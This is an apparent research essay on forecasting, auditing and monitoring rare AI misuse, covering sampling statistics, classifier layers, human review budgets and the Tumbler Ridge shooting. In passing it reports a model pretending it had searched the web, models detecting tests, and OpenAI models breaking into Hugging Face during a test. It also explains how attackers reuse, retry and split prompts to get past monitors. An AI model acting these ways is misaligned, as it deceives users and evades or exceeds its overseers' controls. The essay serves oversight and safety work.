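In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations once the new model was in use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

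The forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. This happened 35 times per 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 1.7. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live product. The change in prompts alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, so ordinary use didn't change much from one release to the next.

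Assuming that nothing would change from the previous model predicted rates of misbehaviour about as well overall as the simulation did, although the simulation was better for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. The simulation also counts failures without extrapolating, so it will probably miss very rare ones. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

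Models can often recognise ordinary tests, and using real conversations avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from ordinary tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast based on that test will be too optimistic, no matter how good the statistics are.

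### Attackers don't choose prompts at random

Each of these forecasts applies to a particular source of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to how the model responds. OpenAI's results suggest the first assumption is reasonable for ordinary users over a few months, but it could fail suddenly if a company gives its model a new ability, such as making payments, because old conversations contain no requests to use it.

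Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for prompts that work and then reuse them. Suppose one prompt works half the time, and people would normally send it once in every 100 million prompts. If somebody posts it on a forum and others use it 10,000 times, it will cause 5,000 failures. A forecast could be exactly right about how often the worst prompt works and still be wrong about the number of failures by a factor of thousands. Attackers can also keep trying. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts.

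Forecasts for single prompts also miss harmful tasks that users divide into innocent-looking requests, as some of the operators in Anthropic's case studies did. The model may be right to answer each request on its own, in which case none of the answers would count as a failure.

### A likely failure is not necessarily a severe one

Even with a perfect forecast of failures, we wouldn't know whether harm is heavy tailed. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails half the time and the others fail once in 100,000 attempts. If people send all the prompts equally often, that one prompt causes 98% of the failures. But if every failure costs somebody $100, severity has no tail.

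Even if every prompt is equally likely to fail, a few failures can cause most of the losses. Testers who looked only at elicitation probabilities would see nothing unusual about any prompt.

If a single working recipe for a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, a company mainly needs to know whether the model will ever give one, and a forecast of the worst prompt helps to answer that. For fraud or faulty payments, the company also needs to know how much people lose, and it can't learn that from test prompts because nobody loses money in a test.

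## How much can an audit learn from a sample of real conversations?

An auditor who wants to know how much harm a model does might ask the company for a sample of real conversations and read them. How many the auditor needs depends on the goal. Finding one severe case takes the fewest conversations, estimating how common such cases are takes more, and estimating the total harm may take more than anyone could read.

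### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model every day, and one in a million is severe. That makes about 100 severe conversations a day, but an auditor who reads 10,000 random conversations has only a 1% chance of finding one.

If n random conversations contain no severe case, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which n conversations would have a 5% chance of containing no severe case, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. After 10,000 conversations with no severe case, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 severe conversations a day out of 100 million.

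By the same rule, if one conversation in a million is severe, an auditor must read about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe case. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the auditor needs around 25 severe cases, which means reading about 25 million conversations.

Total harm is harder to estimate because a few of the worst severe cases can account for much of it. If the severity of these cases follows a power law with α = 1.2, like the French cybercrime complaints, the worst 1% of severe cases account for 46% of the harm. A sample with 25 severe cases has a 78% chance of including none of the worst 1%.

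| Aim | Severe cases needed | Random conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| Find a severe case (95% chance) | 1 | 3 million |
| Estimate the rate to within about 20% | 25 | 25 million |
| Include one of the worst 1% of severe cases (95% chance) | 300 | 300 million |

The sample in the last row is only a minimum for estimating total harm, because one case from the worst 1% is little evidence of how bad the others are. Even that minimum equals three days of all the model's traffic.

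Random samples work much better for problems that are less rare. The study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations found more than 1,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The same sample would probably have included only one or two cases of a problem that occurs once in a million conversations.

Social networks have had this problem for years. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) considers violations that make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the posts left after automatic removal. People can label only a few thousand posts, so on many days they find no violations. The paper recommends publishing an upper bound on those days, since an estimate of zero would be misleading.

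### Reading the suspicious conversations first

Auditors can find severe cases faster if they know which kinds of conversation are more likely to contain them. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into groups, read a random sample from each, and weight every case by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Importance sampling of model outputs uses the same kind of weighting.

Suppose the company has a filter that flags 1% of conversations and catches 90% of the severe ones. On an average day, the flagged million conversations contain 90 severe cases and the other 99 million contain ten. A flagged conversation is then 90 times as likely to be severe as a random one. To have a 95% chance of finding a severe case, an auditor needs to read about 33,000 flagged conversations instead of 3 million random ones.

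Estimating the rate still requires reading some conversations that the filter didn't flag. Here is what happens if the auditor reads 300,000 from each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 1 million | 99 million |
| Severe cases per day | 90 | 10 |
| Conversations read | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Severe cases the auditor expects to find | 27 | 0.03 |
| Weight of each case found | 3.3 | 330 |

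In 97% of such audits, the auditor finds no severe case outside the flagged group and estimates about 90 a day, which is slightly too low. In the other 3%, the auditor finds one missed case, which counts as 330 and raises the estimate to about 420. The estimates average out to the true figure of 100, but almost every audit that comes close to it does so without finding any of the severe cases outside the flagged group.

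The jump is much worse for total harm because the weight multiplies the loss. If the missed case cost somebody $1 million, it adds $330 million to the estimated daily total. If auditors discarded such cases as flukes whenever they appeared, the estimates would be too low on average.

Reporting the two groups separately would be more honest. The auditor could say that the flagged conversations contain about 90 severe cases, give or take 15. For the unflagged conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 990. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how many severe cases the filter misses, and reading more flagged conversations would not reduce it.

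*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a bad filter doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide which of the sampled items are violations. It only makes the sample less efficient. But an unbiased estimate is correct only on average over many audits, so someone who can run just one may still get a result that is far off.

### What does a conversation have instead of a price?

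Financial auditors also check a small sample of items, some of which matter far more than others. They often sample invoices in proportion to their value. Suppose an auditor makes 100 selections this way from $10 million of recorded invoices. Each selection represents $100,000 of the total, and a $50,000 invoice is 500 times as likely to come up on each selection as a $100 one. If one selected invoice is entirely fake, the estimated value of fake invoices rises by $100,000, whether that invoice was for $100 or $50,000.

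This solves most of the problem of heavy tails. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value, so no single finding can add more than $100,000 to the estimate, however much the invoices vary in size. The method is much worse at finding invoices that are too low. A $1 million bill entered as $100 will almost never be sampled.

A conversation has no recorded value. For an ordinary chat, the closest substitute is a classifier's risk score, which is a guess. A harmful conversation with a low score is like the bill entered as $100, since the auditor will rarely select it and must give it an enormous weight if they do. Agents are easier to audit when each task has a known spending limit, such as $10,000. The auditor can then sample tasks in proportion to their limits, because a limit caps the direct loss from payments just as an invoice's recorded value caps its overstatement.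 Spending limits don't cap the harm from leaked data or the harm to someone's health.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, knows how many times people viewed each post, which is a partial substitute for value. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to violating posts. Every day, Pinterest samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label them, and corrects for the sampling probabilities. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts per label as sampling by views alone.

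Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimates worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting posts by views times the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Squaring the score first narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made it almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because the estimate then depended on a handful of posts.

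Pinterest's method estimates how common violations are, which is simpler than estimating total harm. Because it counts every violating view equally, a company that used it on conversations would not learn how heavy the tail of harm is.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Language models can read 25 million conversations, which is too many for people, and cost is probably not the main obstacle. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing traffic, cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations, so 25 million would cost about $12,000 at that price. This is only a rough guide, because Clio summarises and groups conversations and doesn't grade each one for severity.

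The main obstacle is false alarms, as in OpenAI's counts of messages that show signs of psychosis. If one conversation in a million is severe and a model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a rate Dobi and colleagues use as an example, the model raises about 1,000 false alarms for every severe conversation.

Sampling weights make this worse. In the stratified audit above, a grader with this error rate would raise about 300 false alarms among the 300,000 unflagged conversations. Each would count as 330 cases, so for a group that contains ten severe cases a day, the auditor would estimate roughly 99,000.

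If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, there is a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where f is the fraction of harmless items that the grader flags and r is the fraction of real cases that it catches. Suppose the grader flags 0.19% of posts, f is 0.1% and r is 90%. The true rate is then 0.09/89.9, or about 0.1%.

The correction works for violations this common but not for those that occur once in a million conversations. The measured rate is then almost entirely false alarms, and a tiny error in the false-alarm rate f can exceed the true rate. To estimate the true rate to within about 20%, people would need to check some 30 billion harmless conversations to measure f precisely enough.

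A more practical solution is for people to review everything the model flags. In a random sample of 3 million conversations, they would read about 3,000 false alarms to find around three real cases. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would count about 30 false cases along with the three real ones. So several reviewers would have to check each case, and they would need a clear definition of "severe", since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed.

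When an alert goes off, Pinterest labels the same posts again and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts before it accepts that anything has changed. Dobi and colleagues say that the false positives are usually borderline posts, not innocent ones. Something similar may be true of conversations. Many false positives would then be moderate harms that the grader had exaggerated, and they would still distort any estimate of the tail.

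### Harm outside the sampled conversation

Even a perfect grader can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. Suppose an operator spreads a fraud over 1,000 conversations from one account, and an auditor samples one conversation in 10,000. The auditor has a 9.5% chance of seeing any of the fraudulent conversations and a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more. One of them alone would probably look harmless.

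The auditor could instead sample conversations and then read the full history of each account that comes up. An account with 1,000 conversations is then nearly 1,000 times as likely to come up as an account with one. The auditor knows how many conversations each account had, so that count can play the same role as an invoice's value. This works well for finding heavy users with a harmful aim or a growing dependence on the model. But it fails if someone spreads 1,000 conversations across 1,000 accounts, and it requires access to a lot more private information.

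Like the companies' own records, a sample of conversations doesn't show what happened after the conversations ended. Follow-up interviews with a random sample of users could help auditors study common harms. For rare harms, starting with known victims and looking for the conversations that led to their losses would probably be more efficient, but this would reveal only harm that somebody had already connected with a model.

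### What Clio shows, and what it leaves out

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a tool of the same name that can sometimes connect accounts an auditor would otherwise read separately. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, this method put 94% in the right category.

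In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them.

Clio can also show where a filter is weak. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's own ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, but only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The filter in the example above caught 90% of severe cases, but a real filter's catch rate may differ greatly between topics. Auditors could use Clio's groups to decide where to read more unflagged conversations.

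Clio's design, though, makes it nearly useless for studying the extreme tail. To protect privacy, it normally discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so a conversation that led to a unique catastrophe would disappear from the results or end up inside a larger group. Anthropic's safety staff can turn off this limit and trace results to accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues still describe Clio as "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", because it looks for what many conversations have in common.

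Outside researchers have now used the tool, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose their own questions and could publish unflattering results, but they saw only the groups and their sizes, not the conversations themselves. A kind of case that occurs once in a million conversations has a 22% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 250,000, and the privacy limit would then probably hide it.

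The samples also left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through its developer interface. Anthropic removed or edited groups that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. Those shares are much larger than one in a million, and people who evade safeguards may well cause more harm than average.

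The descriptions of the groups can make problems look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one. People outside Anthropic can't check the descriptions because they can't read the original conversations. Anthropic advises against using the groups to make strong claims about how common harms are, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

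### What outside auditors may see

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. It found more information than ever before about how people use AI, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the figures companies release, "There is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). She co-leads the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real conversations independently of the companies.

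*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits in which evaluators worked inside AI companies, both to study the companies' own agents rather than customers' conversations. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

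The OpenAI investigation was also very limited. Three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The chief executives of both companies have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with internal agents and model alignment, so this access may not extend to customer traffic for some time.

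European law could give auditors more information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

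The European Union's rules for these audits are unusually strong. The company must give the auditor all necessary data, including personal data, and access to its computer systems and staff. The auditor chooses the size and method of any sample without interference from the company and must justify the choice in its report. The first report on ChatGPT should be finished by about the end of 2027.

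It's unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the rest of the chat service may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The audit rules do mention chat functions built on language models. If the Commission takes a narrower view, auditors might never see the conversations in which people confide in ChatGPT or ask it for help with fraud.

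The rules also require a representative sample. An auditor could meet that requirement with 10,000 random conversations and would almost certainly find nothing severe. The rules also seem to allow a stratified sample, since it represents the whole when weighted correctly and the rules require auditors to consider the different groups within the data. The auditor would need the company's risk scores for all the traffic, not just the sample, to pick out suspicious conversations and work out how much weight to give each one.

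## How should a monitoring budget be divided?

An auditor reads conversations to measure how much harm a model does. The company that runs the model also reads them to stop harm, for example by banning a fraudster or calling the police. Its software can check every conversation, but its staff can read only a tiny fraction, so the company must choose which ones staff read.

### From a cheap check to an investigation

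Companies usually monitor for misuse in layers. A check that takes little compute runs on all traffic, a stronger model rechecks the flagged traffic, people review some of what is left, and investigators look into the most worrying accounts.

Anthropic uses the first two layers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A very small classifier, called a probe, monitors signals Claude already computes while writing a reply. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier checks both sides of the conversation to determine whether to block the reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system adds about 1% to the computation required and blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. The company's first system added 23.7% and blocked 0.38%.

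The first check can use most of a monitoring system's compute, even if it needs less per exchange than the second, because it runs on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version of its system that used a small language model for the first check and one needing about three times as much compute for the second. About 10% of traffic reached the second check. If the first check uses one unit of compute per exchange, then over 100 exchanges the first check uses 100 units and the second uses 30. The first check therefore accounts for 77% of the total, and reducing the second check's compute could save at most 23%. The final version, which used a probe for the first check, needed an eighth as much compute as the intermediate one.

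OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm. A reasoning model then judges that content against a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The 16% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 1%, which covers only one group of harms.

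The stronger check still makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores of 83% and 81% for the company's internal reasoning model on two public test sets. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations the model catches. If both were 80%, one flag in five would be wrong and one violation in five would be missed. Violations are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in most test sets, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong.

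Human review costs far more per conversation than either check. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a price of $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written for a small safety model. If the model reads 3,000 tokens per conversation, including the policy, and writes 300, it can check 100 million conversations for about $31,500. Suppose a human reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each conversation. Reviewing 10,000 of those conversations, or 0.01%, would then take about 100 people a full working day and cost $25,000, roughly as much as having the model check all 100 million.

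At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a system monitoring 100 million exchanges a day would raise 50,000 false alarms, five times as many as 100 people could review if each read 100 a day. Anthropic's classifiers block replies automatically, so nobody has to read every flagged exchange. Human judgment is harder to avoid when deciding whether to ban someone or call the police.

Companies publish little about how many reviewers they have. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) counts everyone in the company's safety teams, including those who train models and write the rules for their behaviour. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

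OpenAI's reviewers look at a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a limited subset of cases reaches that stage. Anthropic's investigators try to work out who somebody is, what they were doing and how. They also use tips from outside the company, and their findings help improve the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*.

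Investigations can reveal dangers that a single flag can't. Among the 832 banned hackers in its earlier study, Anthropic found no correlation between how dangerous they were and whether they used a chat window, a coding tool or the developer interface. The more dangerous ones had often built software around the model that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

### Which flags should people read first?

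Suppose a company can afford 10,000 human reviews a day, and its software sorts flags into three queues. The first is for spam, the second for conversations with people who may be in crisis, and the third for weapons and major cyberattacks. For now, assume that reviewing a true case prevents all of its harm.

| | Spam | Crisis | Weapons and major cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
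| Share of flags that are true | 40% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm per true case | 1 unit | 50 units | 100,000 units |
| Harm averted per review | 0.4 units | 5 units | 100 units |
| Best number of reviews | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm averted per day | 1,200 units | 25,000 units | 200,000 units |

The company would avert the most harm by reading the whole weapons queue first, then the whole crisis queue, and using the rest of its budget on spam. This averts 226,200 of the 245,000 units of harm in the three queues, or 92%. Reading flags at random from all three would avert only about 43,000 units.

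A manager who judged reviewers by how many violations they confirmed would rate the best plan poorly. Under that plan, reviewers confirm about 1,700 violations a day, only two of them in the weapons queue. If they read only spam, they would confirm 4,000 a day but avert only 4,000 units of harm, less than 2% of what the best plan averts.

The figure of 100,000 units is a guess, but the company could have overestimated the severity 20-fold without changing the order. Weapons stay in first place unless the true severity is below 5,000 units, and they fall behind spam only if it is below 400.

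The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they let through. If a true weapons case does only 100 units of harm and the company reads that queue first, it gives up 2,000 spam reviews and averts 600 fewer units a day than it could have. If a true case does 100,000 units and the company puts the queue last, it never gets to it and averts about 199,000 fewer units a day than it could have.

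Experience may lead the company to make the more harmful mistake. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 true weapons cases do 100 units of harm and one does 100 million, for an average of about 100,000. Reviewers find about 730 true cases a year, so there is a 48% chance that they find no 100-million-unit case in a given year. Every case on record would then have a severity of 100 units, and the evidence would seem to support moving the queue to last place.

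But the same reasoning could justify spending almost the whole budget on weapons conversations. The company could loosen its filter so that less suspicious conversations fill the queue. At 100,000 units per true case, these would be worth reading before spam even if only one in 200,000 were true. Reviewers would spend their days reading almost entirely harmless conversations because of a severity that nobody has measured.

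### Measuring harm takes different reviews from preventing it

To prevent harm, a company should put each review where it averts the most harm, but to measure harm, it should sample more where harm varies most from case to case. In the three queues, both aims happen to favor the weapons queue. If 1,000 reviews were used only for measurement, the usual rule for stratified samples would assign more than 980 to that queue, because each flag there represents either no harm or 100,000 units of harm.

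Prevention and measurement conflict when all the cases in a queue are alike. Suppose a fourth queue contains 1,000 copies of one known scam, all true positives and each worth 10 units. This queue would rank second for prevention, ahead of the crisis conversations, but a handful of reviews is enough for measurement because the rest would add almost no information.

The goals of preventing harm and measuring it conflict even more over conversations that nobody flagged. Reviewing these conversations almost never prevents harm, but they accounted for nearly all the uncertainty in the earlier audit example. A company that reviews only flagged conversations can't find out what its filters miss.

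Speed also matters for prevention. If someone is planning an attack for tomorrow, reviewing the conversation next week is too late to stop it, whereas a random sample is as useful next month as it is today.

If the company moved 500 of its 10,000 daily reviews from spam to a random sample of unflagged traffic, it would avert 200 fewer units of harm, a reduction of less than 0.1%. The sample would be too small to find severe harms that occur once in a million conversations, but it would show whether a filter had started to miss something common. Software could read a much larger sample and pass the doubtful cases to people.

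### The account that OpenAI banned before a mass shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's software had flagged the account in June 2025 for content about gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen staff reviewed it. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's threshold for referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter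 to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) later found that the killer had planned violence and imagined or role-played mass shootings in dozens of chats. A Chinese summary of that investigation, 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), puts the number at 39 or more, within a record of over 28,000 exchanges on two accounts. ChatGPT tried to discourage the user in more than 2,000 messages. OpenAI's managers and lawyers had judged the material fantasy and were also concerned about privacy.

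More reviews would not have changed this outcome, because the flag had already reached the right people and the decision depended on where the company had set its threshold. Two days after the ban, the user logged in with another existing account and continued the conversations for months. OpenAI connected the two accounts only after the killer's name became public.

OpenAI has since changed how it applies the threshold. Its criteria now allow a referral even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new protocol. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. The April 2026 policy still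 requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the main change is in what reviewers accept as evidence of such a risk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is now suing the company in California. OpenAI denies legal responsibility for the killer's crimes.

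The old threshold was probably too high, but we know about this account because a shooting followed. We don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone. If one in 100 of these owners went on to kill eight people, 100 referrals might save eight lives and would send the police to 99 people who were never going to attack anybody. If it were one in 100,000, the case for referring them all would be much weaker. OpenAI could help others estimate this rate by publishing how many accounts it reviews for violence, how many it refers, and what the police find.

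OpenAI has so far published one figure: it made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks and has not published a threshold for making them.

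### What a review really averts

The three-queue example assumed that reviewing a true case averts all of its harm. The return of the Tumbler Ridge user shows why this is too optimistic. A banned user can open another account, switch to another company's model, or run a model on their own computer. The company's records may then show less harm even though total harm has not fallen.

Suppose a review averts all the harm from a true spam case, a fifth of the harm from a crisis, and only 1% of the harm from a weapons case, because serious attackers usually find another way. A review is then worth 0.4 units in the spam queue and one unit in each of the other queues. Weapons reviews would be worth less than spam reviews if they averted less than 0.4% of the harm. That threshold is still low, but the queues are much closer in value than they appeared in the table.

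How much harm a review averts also depends on what the company does next. A referral can avert more than a ban because it deals with the person rather than only the account. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that it may pause accounts after several such chats. These measures probably avert less harm per case than a successful referral, but the company can use them much more often because a mistake does less damage.

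An investigation can avert more harm than spending the same time on reviews. Suppose investigators need two working days to find every account of a spammer who would otherwise do 2,000 units of harm. The same time would allow about 200 spam reviews, which would avert only 80 units. Most of that advantage disappears if the spammer returns with new accounts within a day.

The example also leaves out the harm of false accusations. Of the 2,000 daily flags in the weapons queue, 1,998 are false. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of those, they would accuse about 20 innocent people a day and catch two guilty ones. A wrongful arrest is much harder to undo than a wrongful ban, which can be reversed on appeal.

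One of OpenAI's referrals led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and is now banned from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved the child's life or jailed an innocent man.

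If weapons reviews avert all the harm, false accusations outweigh the benefit only if each one does more than 10,000 units of harm. If the reviews avert only 1% of the harm, that threshold falls to 100 units, or twice the harm of a crisis case. Nearly two months in jail could plausibly be that bad, so a company that can't avert much of the harm should be more reluctant to accuse people.

The reviews also invade people's privacy. Under the best plan in the example, strangers read 10,000 conversations a day, and about 8,300 of them are false alarms. In the crisis queue alone, they read the private conversations of 4,500 people a day who weren't in the danger that the software flagged. This does some harm even though OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. If people learn that mentioning suicide brings in a human reader, some will stop mentioning it, and the company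 will lose the chance to help them.

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. A company that wanted to intrude less on users overall could cut this reading before it cut reviews of possible violence.

### Which incidents does the law count as serious?

Incident-reporting laws also affect a monitoring budget, since a company has to be able to find the incidents it must report. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The threshold is fairly low, since one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental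 rights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, concentrates on the far tail. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm that results from such a risk. They must also report any death or injury that results from stolen model weights or a loss of control over the model.

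The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight victims and injured about 25, would have been severe enough for the European definition if it had happened in the EU and a regulator had decided that ChatGPT contributed to it. It would fall short of California's threshold of 50 casualties. Neither law is designed for petty scams, however large their combined losses. A company that monitored only what it had to report would therefore neglect common harms.

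### How much should every kind of harm get?

The argument for concentrating on the tail is that reviewers are scarce and a review in the weapons queue may avert 250 times as much harm as one in the spam queue. Software can handle some of the common cases, and a spam message that gets through does little damage. If the severity estimates are roughly right, treating the queues equally would allow much more harm.

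But if nobody reads a queue, the company gets no evidence from it that its severity estimate is wrong. OpenAI had this problem with psychological distress before its investigators started looking for it. Spammers may also send more spam once they notice that nobody stops them. In the example, the company leaves 47,000 spam flags unread every day, containing 18,800 units of harm.

User reports can be neglected too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content as a test, and 19 got no response, according to *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one group can't show how OpenAI treats reports in general. Still, a user who reports a harmful answer has already found it, so ignoring the report seems wasteful.

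Minimum coverage is cheapest in the automated layers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm. If ten kinds of harm each needed a separate system that added 1% to computing costs, the systems would add 10% in total. That is substantial, but less than the 16% that OpenAI has sometimes spent on safety reasoning.

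With human reviewers, the cost of a minimum depends on how tight the budget is. At 10,000 reviews a day, the best plan already includes 3,000 for spam, so a modest minimum costs nothing. Now suppose the company can afford only 2,000. If it gives them all to weapons, it averts 200,000 units. Here is what happens if it guarantees some reviews to each of the other two queues:

| Guaranteed reviews for spam and for crisis | Reviews left for weapons | Harm averted per day | Loss |
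|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200,000 units | None |
| 50 each | 1,900 | 190,270 units | 5% |
| 400 each | 1,200 | 122,160 units | 39% |

Fifty reviews a day would find about 150 true crisis cases a month, enough to notice if the share of true flags doubled or the cases became much worse. A minimum about this size seems worth a 5% loss, especially since that loss is based on a guess of 100,000 units. A minimum of 400 reviews would be hard to justify on the same grounds, because most would add little to what the company learned from the first 50.

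Even if the company sets a small minimum for measurement, it still has to decide what it owes people in the crisis queue. With only 50 reviews a day, it would leave about 495 true cases unread, and some of the people in those cases might be in immediate danger. The company could hire more reviewers. At the $2.50 per review assumed earlier, reading the entire queue would cost $12,500 a day, or $25 for each true case.
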